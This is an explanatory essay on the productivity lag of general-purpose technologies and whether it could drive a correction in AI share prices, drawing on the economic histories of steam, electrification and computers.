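# The lag between adopting a general-purpose technology and gaining from it, as an explanation for market corrections

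## What is the lag, and how could it explain a fall in share prices?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electric power and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). Firms had the three older technologies for decades before productivity across the economy clearly rose. The lag is the time between wide adoption of a technology, or heavy investment in it, and a visible rise in productivity. Some economists and investors expect AI to follow the same pattern. They argue that buyers have paid for AI shares as if the gains were close, so the shares must fall.

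The definition comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who set out three properties in *General purpose technologies: "Engines of growth"?* (1995).

- **Pervasiveness.** Many industries use the technology. Steam engines pumped water out of mines, drove looms and pulled trains.
- **Room for improvement.** It goes on getting better and cheaper long after it first appears. Chipmakers have been fitting more transistors onto a chip since the 1960s.
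- **Innovational complementarities.** Each improvement makes inventing easier in the industries that use the technology, and their inventions raise demand for the next improvement. Small electric motors gave appliance makers something to build the washing machine around.

A lag can come from innovational complementarities. Much of the gain from a general-purpose technology depends on inventions that other firms have yet to make, and the company selling the technology cannot make them for those firms. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that firms dealing with each other at arm's length would innovate too little and too late.

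### Using it, gaining from it, profiting from it

Years can separate four events that people often treat as one: a firm starts using a technology, it begins to use it intensively, its productivity rises, and someone's profit rises. The later events may never happen.

First use is the easiest to count. In his speech *AI and the euro area economy*, European Central Bank executive board member Philip Lane (2026) cited a survey in which the share of euro area employees using AI at work rose from 26% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. The internet and the personal computer each took about a decade to reach that share. But respondents reported only whether they used AI in their work, so someone who drafts one email a month with it counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

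Even regular use of a technology doesn't necessarily raise output, because the hours workers save don't add to productivity if they do nothing in particular with them. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% saved eight hours a week through regular use of AI. Most said they had little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and half were not spending it on more strategic work.

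Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, divides firms into three groups along these lines. He told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that some firms are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI but are not yet producing more. Most firms have not really started, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. The average gain across all firms would look very small.

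One division of Ricoh, a digital services company, went through most of the sequence. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied what happened when Ricoh handed low-level insurance claims work to AI. By Rogelberg's account, Ricoh paid outside consultants about $500,000 and spent $200,000 a month on AI fees. The work cost three times as much as having employees do it by hand, and headcount fell only from 44 to 39. The division's productivity eventually tripled, though Cappelli stresses how long that took. The lag describes when the users of a technology gain, but most of the shares at issue belong to its suppliers, and Ricoh's consultants and AI vendor had income from the start.

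Users can also gain from a technology without its suppliers making a profit. In *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector* (2026; "ROI" is return on investment), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, considers what would happen if the price of AI output fell towards zero for most uses. He argues that there would not be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet), even if demand for computing surged. Customers would keep the benefit, so productivity could rise on schedule while the suppliers' shares still disappointed investors.

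### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, which makes it the part of growth that more inputs do not explain. Economists usually estimate its growth by subtraction:

growth in total factor productivity ≈ growth in output − ⅓ × growth in capital − ⅔ × growth in hours

The weights are the rough shares of national income that go to capital and to labour.

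For example, an office processes 1,000 claims a week in 100 hours of work, or 10 claims an hour. It then buys 6% more computing equipment and keeps the same hours. If output rises to 1,020 claims, labour productivity rises by 2%. The extra equipment accounts for the whole increase (a third of 6% is 2%), so total factor productivity is unchanged. If output rises to 1,030 claims, labour productivity rises by 3% and total factor productivity by 1%. If output rises to only 1,010 claims, labour productivity still rises by 1%, but total factor productivity falls by 1% because the office gets less output from its labour and equipment combined.

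This matters during an investment boom, because a country can raise output per hour by buying more machines, without using anything more efficiently. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said this has happened in America. He calculated that the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which fell on the 2026 data.

The two measures, and the periods they cover, are also easy to mix up when comparing forecasts. Among the estimates that Lane collected, Daron Acemoglu's has AI adding at most 0.66% to total factor productivity over ten years, while another has a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, which is about ten times as much. An OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year refers to labour productivity, so it cannot be compared directly with either.

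Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, gives two growth figures that aren't directly comparable. US labour productivity grew at an annualised 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, while a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder grew by 0.2% over the year. Frey calls both labour productivity, but he links the second to the bank's page on total factor productivity, and one figure covers a quarter and the other a year. He is still right that part of the productivity growth in any good quarter comes from working people and machines harder.

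### What a share price is

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its price depends on how large investors expect those profits to be, when they expect them, and how heavily they mark down money that comes later and may not come at all:

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E[\text{profit}_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here *P* is the price, *E*[profit] is the profit investors expect in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return they require. Part of *r* is a risk premium, which compensates them for risk they cannot diversify away. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Qianan Wang and Chen, 2026) uses free cash flow, the cash left after investment, in place of profit. The two can differ greatly for a company that is building data centres.

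At a discount rate of 8%, $100 due in five years is worth $68 today. At 10%, it is worth $62. If the rate stays at 8% but the money comes in year ten, it is worth $46, about a third less than if it came in year five. But a delay makes the price fall only if it surprises investors. If they had expected the money in year ten all along, they would have paid only $46 to begin with.

A *correction* is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from a recent high, and the word does not imply that the earlier price was wrong. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had a correction in a single week of November 2026. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) interpreted that fall as investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, not of the technology. A *repricing* is a lasting change in an asset's price that happens because investors revise the profits they expect or the discount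 rate they apply. A *bubble* is a price above what expected profits can support at a plausible discount rate.

Wang and Chen write the price in a bubble as the sum of two parts, one that future cash flows support and one that lasts only while buyers expect to sell to somebody else for more. Nobody observes the first part, so analysts have to estimate it, and an analyst who declares a bubble may have left out some of the company's prospects.

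The lag can explain a fall in share prices through repricing, without a bubble. An investor who honestly expects large gains in 2027 and pays accordingly has misjudged the timing if the gains come in 2035, but has not paid a bubble price in this sense.

### The argument in five steps

Slok wrote in June 2026 that the value of AI companies depends on the promise that profit margins will rise at the 493 companies in the S&P 500 outside the seven technology giants. Most of those companies must first redesign processes and sort out their data. If the upturn in productivity takes "five years rather than five months", shares face a "painful repricing". Ming Lu, a senior advisory partner at the investment firm KKR, makes a similar argument in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* (2026). He says investors are counting on efficiency gains across the economy to replace data-centre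 construction as the source of growth by 2027, but he expects that to happen much later.

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. The gains from general-purpose technologies arrive late.
3. Current prices of AI shares make sense only if the gains arrive early.
4. Investors will soon discover that the gains are late.
5. Therefore prices will fall in the near term.

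Each premise answers to a different kind of evidence, and support for one is often mistaken for support for the rest.

**Is AI a general-purpose technology?** The evidence is how many industries have adopted AI, whether it keeps getting better and cheaper, and whether the industries using it are building new products and methods on top of it. The last takes longest to show. Lane accepts the label, calling AI "potentially transformative", but says that steam, electricity and computers mostly made existing processes cheaper, whereas AI may also speed up research itself. If so, the older technologies are a weaker guide to when the gains from AI will arrive, and the strongest case for premise 1 starts to undermine premise 2.

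The evidence that the gains arrive late is partly historical, but that sample is small. It consists mainly of the slow electrification of factories and the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The rest of the evidence is the present gap between gains on single tasks and gains across whole economies. In June 2026, the *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, put typical time savings in task-level studies at 20 to 50%, compared with estimates of less than 1% for aggregate productivity growth over a long horizon.

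A lag would produce such a gap, but so would a technology whose gains stay small, in which case the missing profits would never arrive. Frey's view is closer to the second case. He thinks AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided, and that we would be lucky to see it match even the short computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. A few years of flat productivity is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't prove that there is a lag.

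**Do prices depend on early gains?** The BIS calculated the earnings growth that would justify the share prices of the largest companies. The required rates were well above recent historical benchmarks, and often above even what the technology firms among them had achieved over their short histories. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise finds that valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

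A high share price, though, can reflect either a moderate profit expected soon or an enormous one expected later. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) describes the valuations of the large technology firms as increasingly reflecting long-run income from AI. A lower discount rate could also explain part of a high price, since BIS economists found that risk premia on the largest US shares had shrunk markedly since the pandemic. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) suggests that people who fear AI will take their income will pay extra for AI shares as partial insurance. None of this refutes premise 3, but it makes a high share price poor evidence that investors expect profits soon.

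**Will investors find out soon?** Events such as earnings reports, cuts in customers' AI budgets, or a halt in lending could force investors to find out. According to figures that Slok cited and Rogelberg reported, profit margins at the seven giants rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the other 493 companies stayed near 10%. Slok expects firms that see no quick return to slow their spending. The BIS describes how disappointing returns could lead to a sudden pullback in financing and then a long slump in investment.

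However, mispricing can last. In the large literature that Wang and Chen review, one explanation is that betting against a popular share is risky and sometimes impossible, and another is that sophisticated traders may prefer to ride the price up. They also cite evidence that steep run-ups in an industry's shares make a crash more likely but don't reliably lower average returns. This evidence is of little use for predicting when a crash will happen.

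A fall in prices would not by itself prove the argument right either. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) warned in January that AI firms might not earn enough to justify their valuations. That warning covers gains that never come as well as gains that come late. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports two other triggers that the ECB named: worries about financing and competition from cheaper AI models. Cheaper models could drive down AI developers' share prices while shortening the lag for their customers.

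The conclusion can also be false even if premise 2 is true. Investors may already have allowed for the delay. Suppliers may earn well during it. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, for example, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, more than double the figure of a year before. Or investors may discover the delay so late that the gains arrive first. Stephen Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, starts from the same lag as Slok and Lu but draws nearly the opposite lesson for investors. He expects the gains to show once companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it, and he complains that nobody is investing in anticipation of this.

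## Why did steam and electric power take decades to raise productivity?

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam's effect on British productivity peaked about a century later. Electric power was quicker, with the American productivity boom of the 1920s coming about forty years after the first commercial power stations. The delays had different causes. Steam power stayed expensive for decades. Electric motors worked well from early on, and economic historians still disagree about whether factory owners were slow to redesign their factories or couldn't get cheap electricity.

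### Steam stayed expensive

In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower. Water wheels supplied the same amount, and the engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much they could have added to growth in output per worker. Part of the gain came from having more engines:

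contribution from more engines = steam engines' share of national income × growth in steam horsepower per worker

Steam power grew quickly from the start, but from almost nothing, so it added little to productivity at first. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income, so steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker grew at the same rate, but the engines' share of national income was 2.2%, so steam added 0.09 percentage points.

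The rest of the gain came from cheaper power. A horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Multiplying the saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years that is about 0.05% a year.

Crafts did similar sums for the railways, which ran on steam too. His totals for the contribution to yearly growth in British labour productivity, in percentage points, are:

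| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Until the early 1840s, a mill owner with a good river had little reason to switch to steam. In a textile mill near Manchester, a horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Watt's engines ran at low pressure, and engineers only later worked out how much coal high pressure could save. A job that took 30 pounds of coal in the engines before Watt's took 12.5 pounds in his and 5 pounds in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, used high pressure early in the century, but it didn't pay in textile mills until a better boiler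 arrived in the early 1840s. In the United States, steam did not overtake water power until the 1860s.

Crafts puts the lag at about 80 years, and the journal version, Crafts (2004), dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Neither figure includes spillovers, such as the larger factories and denser industrial towns that better engines made possible. Earlier research found these negligible before 1850, and Crafts thinks they may have been much more important afterwards. Counting them would increase steam's contribution without moving it earlier.

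Steam's lag came mostly from the time engineers took to make a poor technology good, and had little to do with how owners ran their factories. Devine (1983) points out in *From Shafts to Wires* that manufacturers changed their factories far less when they replaced a water wheel with a steam engine than they later did for electricity.

### French cotton mills had to learn how to be factories

Cotton spinning is a better place to look for a lag caused by organisation. Before the spinning machines of the 1760s and 1770s, most spinners were women who worked at home, spinning one thread at a time on a wheel. The machines spun many threads at once, but they usually needed water power and close supervision, so manufacturers had to build factories and bring workers to them.

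Firms usually bring a new technology into an existing business, which makes it hard to separate the technology's effects from what the firm was like before. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) avoids this problem by studying French spinning mills, which were all a new kind of business. Few of the owners had been spinners, and in one sample of 148 establishments most were traders, bankers or commercial employees.

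The researchers compared 340 cotton mills from a government survey of 1806 with 528 from the French manufacturing census of the 1840s. They made the same comparison for ironworks and paper mills, which also adopted new British technology in these decades. Those two industries had used purpose-built plants for centuries, so owners could usually fit the new equipment into their existing set-up.

Output per worker in cotton spinning rose by 82% between 1806 and 1840, after the mills had mechanised. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th, but by 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Productivity grew by 3.9% a year at the 10th percentile and by 1.0% at the 90th. In ironworks and paper mills, productivity also rose, by 68% and 33%, but the more and less productive plants improved together.

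The best cotton mills of 1806 were already fairly close to the productivity the industry would reach a generation later. The machines were good enough, but many owners had set up their factories badly. A mill had to be wide enough for one spinner to work two machines standing back to back, and strong enough to withstand their vibration. It also needed plenty of light, but gas lamps were dangerous around cotton dust. Paying spinners by the piece had worked when they set their own pace at home, but it stopped working once the whole production line set the pace.

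Juhász and her co-authors found traces of this trial and error in the buildings. Early owners chose the number of floors and the proportions of the floor plan almost at random, while later owners settled on a much narrower range. In the early period, mills that opened later were more productive, even allowing for their newer machines. If the hard part had been practice in running the machinery, one would expect the older mills to have been more productive. Early mills near productive neighbours also did better, but the researchers found no such pattern among ironworks or paper mills.

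Most of the badly organised mills closed rather than improved, and new mills with better layouts replaced them. If that is typical, part of the lag before a new technology raises productivity is the time badly organised firms take to fail, and improving the technology would do little to shorten that part.

This is good evidence that reorganisation can delay gains, though it comes from comparing one industry with two others. The early surveys also date from different years (1794 for paper, 1806 for cotton, 1811 for iron), and the early mills' revenues are estimates based on typical prices. These problems affect the average growth rates more than they affect the contrast between good and bad mills, which also held for cotton when measured by total factor productivity.

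### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

American factories already existed when electricity arrived, and their layout depended on how power reached the machines. Devine describes four ways of delivering power to them, which overlapped for decades.

In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these *line shafts* to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning it used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken line shaft stopped a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Belts ran between floors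 through holes that helped fires spread.

In the first electric factories, the owner replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement close to the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. The current came from a dam upriver. Electricity helped mills because they no longer had to stand beside their source of power, and it helped small workshops because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. But the looms stayed in the same rows, with the same belts running overhead.

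From the early 1890s some manufacturers divided the shafting into short sections and gave each section its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning a total of 5,260 feet of shaft. With this *group drive*, one department could work late without turning the shafts in all the others. The sections could also point in different directions, so factories no longer had to be long and straight. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, where driving the machines by belt from one central shaft would have been very awkward. Manufacturers could now put machines doing related work together in one shop. They could also close up the holes in walls and floors, which lowered many owners' fire insurance costs.

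Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so saving a quarter of it lowered total cost by less than 1%.

The last arrangement, *unit drive*, replaced the shafts with a separate motor on each machine. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have skylights. Machines kept a steadier speed without slipping belts, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. A growing firm could add a building without rehanging shafts. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor area.

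In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Enthusiasts brought these stories to engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less. Even so, a gain of that kind is much larger than a 1% saving on coal, and engineers were discussing it openly twenty years before it appeared in national figures.

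### Half the power was electric before productivity jumped

Devine's figures for American manufacturing make the delay easy to see. The last two columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100:

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
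| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 14% in the first of these decades, 12% in the second and 72% in the third. The electric share rose most in the second decade, the 1910s, when productivity grew least. If motors had raised productivity simply by replacing steam, productivity should have grown fastest in that decade.

Devine attributes the delay to the way factories used early electric motors, most of which turned shafts. He dates the general move to unit drive to the years just after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on which arrangement each factory used, so he infers the date from what engineers were still arguing about, how toolmakers were designing machines, and where factories got their electricity.

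Engineers had reason to disagree about whether to give each machine its own motor (unit drive) or run several machines from a shared one (group drive). Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. A shared motor needed to handle only the average load, since the machines rarely all ran under heavy load at once. As late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses.

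The machines were also unsuited to electric motors, because toolmakers had designed them for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still reported only a trend towards building the motor into the machine. The motor makers couldn't deliver the full benefit of the motor until the lathe makers had redesigned the lathe, which is an example of what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call innovational complementarities.

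Getting electricity was a further obstacle. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, and small firms often couldn't afford their own power plants. By 1919, 57% of the capacity ran on electricity bought from utilities.

### Why an owner might keep the old factory

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous among economists. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), he responded to people puzzled that computers had not yet raised productivity by arguing that electricity had gone through almost the same delay. The explanation he later set out with Gavin Wright depends heavily on *sunk capital*, money that an owner has already spent on buildings and machines and cannot get back.

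Suppose an old shaft-driven factory can make a product for $95 in wages, materials and power. A new electric factory could make it for $80, but the owner would also have to recover $25 per product for the new building and machines, which brings the cost to $105. The owner does better to keep the old factory, because its construction cost is gone whatever happens. Someone starting from scratch faces a different choice. If a new shaft-driven factory would cost $20 per product to build, its total is $115, and the electric factory at $105 is the better buy. The same technology is worth choosing for a new firm and not worth switching to for an old one. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is David's.)

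On this account, the lag can last decades even when firms are well informed and willing to change, because old plants have to wear out or demand has to grow enough for firms to build new ones. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that the 1920s provided the opportunity. Investment was high, and firms building new plants could design them around unit drive, often on a single storey with the machines in sequence.

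Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. It rose 76% over the decade, compared with about 22% for the private economy as a whole. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, so a few inventions can't account for it. Output per unit of capital also rose, after falling for decades, and it rose more in the industries that had electrified more. This is consistent with electrification being a cause, since a factory without shafts spends less on its building and gets more work out of each machine.

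But David and Wright don't think electricity alone caused the acceleration in productivity growth. The First World War and then the immigration laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Electrified factories also gave employers more reason to want experienced, reliable workers, because a mistake at one machine could hold up a continuous flow of work. David's 1990 calculation had linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity, which leaves room for other causes.

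### Or was the electricity just too expensive?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) offer a simpler explanation in *Powering Up Productivity*. They argue that most factories couldn't get cheap electricity, and that the gains came quickly where it was available.

Early on, sending electricity over long distances was difficult or too costly, and hydroelectric plants produced it much more cheaply than most alternatives. Industries that used a lot of power, such as flour milling, therefore had far more to gain in a city near a hydroelectric plant than in a city without one, while industries that used little power had less to gain anywhere. To test this, the researchers measured the gap in productivity growth between power-intensive industries and the rest in places within 70 kilometres of a plant, and compared it with the same gap in places further away. Their data cover 142 industries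 in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940.

By 1900, being near a power plant had raised labour productivity in an industry that used a lot of power (the 75th percentile) by 4% relative to one that used little (the 25th). The advantage grew to about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. It did not exist in 1880, before electricity arrived. Comparing industries across the whole country without regard to location, as earlier studies mostly did, showed gains only in 1930. The two results can both be true because most factories were not near a power plant.

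Fiszbein and his co-authors also found that, within about ten years, industries that used a lot of power and were near hydroelectric plants had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen, a larger share of low-skilled production workers and a wider range of occupations. The researchers conclude that price and supply were the main barrier, and that firms reorganised quickly once electricity was cheap.

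Devine and Fiszbein et al. both discuss a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, that needed electricity in 1893 because it could not easily use the nearby river's power directly. General Electric won the order with the most expensive bid, offering seventeen 65-horsepower motors mounted on the ceiling to drive groups of machines. By one account, the motors were at least six times as powerful as anything the company had built before. Devine uses the mill to show an early customer paying extra for benefits beyond cheap power. Fiszbein et al. use it to show that firms could overcome the technical obstacles early when they had a strong enough reason.

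The case for fast gains is convincing, but it doesn't explain the productivity boom of the 1920s. The method measures differences between industries and between places, so if electricity, or anything else, raised productivity in every industry and city at once, the calculation would remove that gain along with the background trends. The 1920s boom was broad in this way. The local advantage that Fiszbein and his co-authors measured also stopped growing around 1920, when national productivity took off.

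The early dates are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers identified cities with access to hydropower from a 1912 map, so some of the plants may not have existed in 1900. When they used only places that had a plant in 1900, the estimates became much noisier, though there were still gains by 1920. Census records of occupations and capital also don't show how a factory was laid out. A firm could hire fewer craftsmen, buy more machines and still have overhead belts, so the quick reorganisation they found may differ from the slow one Devine described.

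David and Wright are closer to this view than the dispute suggests. They say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when the price of power from regional utilities fell substantially in real terms. The disagreement is about how much of the delay to blame on supply and how much on old factories, and nobody has convincingly separated the two.

### What happened in other countries

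Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, assembled comparable figures on electricity use in manufacturing for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread, and the gains differed widely between countries. This suggests that electric motors did not reliably produce a surge in productivity some decades after their introduction.

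This is a serious problem for the simple version, in which a general-purpose technology spreads and productivity jumps after a delay. It is less of a problem for David and Wright's version, in which the American surge needed cheap purchased power, new factories and a changed labour market at the same time. But it is hard to imagine evidence that would count against their version, because if a country electrifies and has no surge, one can always say that some other condition was missing.

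The national delay in America is well established, and even Fiszbein et al. find it in data for the whole country. The largest gains probably came from the changes electricity let manufacturers make to their factories, since power was a small share of their costs. It is much less certain that slow redesign was the main reason for the delay. French cotton spinning supports that claim better than American electrification does, because the machines were already available there and we can see the badly organised mills disappearing.

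The length of the delay is the least reliable part of this history to apply to another technology. The usual figures are 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, but both are national averages and depend on the chosen start date. An American factory that used a lot of power and was near a hydroelectric plant may have gained within a decade. British industry was still short of cheap purchased power in the 1920s, and David and Wright give this as one reason its productivity grew more slowly than America's in that decade.

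## Why did productivity rise so long after firms bought computers?

Large American organisations had computers by the early 1950s, but productivity growth across the economy didn't pick up until about 1995, and it fell back after about 2004. For most of the time before 1995, firms owned too few computers to change the national figures much. Some economists think firms also lost output while they learned to use the machines, and others think computers were never going to raise productivity as much as electricity had.

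### Two puzzles in one remark

In a 1987 book review for the *New York Times*, Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In the sentence before, which Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) quote in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, he said that everyone felt they had been through a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan. Economists call this the Solow paradox. It raises the questions of why productivity growth fell in the 1970s and why computers didn't push it back up, which may have different answers.

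Growth in US output per hour worked was roughly as follows:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1948–73 | 2.8% |
| 1973–95 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2004–15 | 1.3% |

The first figure is from DeLong (2003), *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, and the others are rounded averages for American business. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at 2.8% annual growth and in 47 years at 1.5%.

### Too few computers to matter

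In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), the Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel asked how much growth people should have expected from computers. They multiplied computers' share of income by the growth in the stock of computers, as Crafts did for steam. They later summed up their answer by saying there was no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations".

In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by 17.5% a year, after allowing for the greater power of newer machines. But hardware earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.25 percentage points a year, when output was growing by 2.8%. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, give these figures for a longer period:

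| Period | Growth in hardware per year | Hardware's share of income | Contribution to output growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 31.4% | 1.0% | 0.28 |
| 1991–95 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 0.24 |
| 1996–99 | 36.0% | 1.8% | 0.62 |

The stock of computers grew almost as fast in the 1970s and 1980s as in the late 1990s, but in the earlier decades it started from very little, like the stock of steam engines in 1800.

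Nobody can observe the income a computer earns, so Oliner and Sichel worked out what it would have to earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer lost about 30% of its value through wear and retirement and another 34% because new machines kept getting cheaper. Adding a normal return of 4% gives 68%. A firm with $1,000 worth of computers therefore needed them to bring in $680 that year, mostly to make up for their falling value.

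This calculation assumes that computers paid off as well as any other investment. It can therefore show that the gains would have been hard to see even if firms had spent their money sensibly, but not whether they did. The result also depends on what counts as a computer. With software and communication equipment included, information technology accounted for 0.45 points of the 1.43% yearly growth in output per hour between 1974 and 1990, or nearly a third. I wouldn't call that negligible, and Oliner and Sichel say the contribution looks small especially for hardware alone.

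Their answer deals with only half of Solow's remark. A small positive contribution can't explain why growth fell by more than a percentage point in the 1970s, and they didn't try to explain the fall.

### Did statisticians miss the gains?

Statisticians can count cars more easily than they can measure a bank's output. When a bank installs cash machines, its customers can withdraw money at midnight, but its measured output may barely change. If computers mostly brought benefits of this kind, productivity rose but statisticians did not record the increase. A year after Solow's review, Baily, Gordon and colleagues (1988) examined this measurement problem in *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*.

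The trouble is that an error of constant size lowers growth equally in every decade. To explain a slowdown, the error has to have grown. One possibility is that the economy shifted towards industries whose output is hard to measure, which by the mid-1990s made up more than 60% of US GDP. Suppose statisticians miss two points of growth a year in those industries, and the industries expand from 50% to 60% of the economy. The missing growth rises from 1.0 to 1.2 points. That accounts for 0.2 points of a slowdown of about 1.3. (The size of the error and the starting share are invented.)

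Hornstein and Krusell proposed in 1996 that faster technological progress makes the measurement error larger, because goods improve faster and the statistics miss much of the improvement. This is difficult to test directly, but it fits the next few years badly. Computers improved even faster in the late 1990s, so the statistics should have missed even more, yet measured productivity growth rose by a percentage point. A change in how the government calculated inflation doesn't explain the rise, because Oliner and Sichel adjusted the older figures to match the newer ones.

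### The cost of learning

Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997), in *1974*, tried to answer both of Solow's questions at once. They built a model in which the arrival of information technology causes the slowdown. A plant starts out using its new equipment badly, and it improves by employing skilled people to work out how to use it:

$$\mu_{\text{next}} = (1-\kappa)\,\mu + \theta\,(1-\mu)\,s^{\phi}$$

Here *μ* is the plant's productivity as a share of its full potential, *s* is the skilled labour it devotes to learning, and *κ* is the rate at which know-how fades. The constants *θ* and *φ* set how much that labour achieves. A plant at 60% of its potential has 40% left to gain, and a plant at 90% has 10%, so the same team of engineers adds a quarter as much in the second plant.

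Greenwood and Yorukoglu also assumed that new plants start further below their potential when equipment is improving faster, because people know less about the latest version. But they assumed that new plants start closer to their potential when more plants already use the technology, because there is more experience to draw on.

In the model, the yearly improvement in equipment then jumps from 3% to 5%, roughly what happened to American equipment prices around 1974. No firm adopts the new technology for eight years, and half of the plants use it only after about 24 years. Growth in output per hour slows for about 20 years, and output per hour takes about 40 years to return to its old trend. Part of the slowdown arises because national accounts treat the wages of people who are learning as a running cost, although the learning is an investment. Counting it as investment would make GDP in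 the model about 9% higher even before the jump.

A 20-year slowdown beginning in 1974 would end in 1994, almost exactly when the actual one did. But Greenwood and Yorukoglu did not choose the model's numbers to fit American data, so the match may be luck. The model's slowdown also comes early partly because they assumed that all work on the old technology stops as soon as the new one appears. When they let the old technology keep improving, firms waited 12 years before switching and the slowdown came later.

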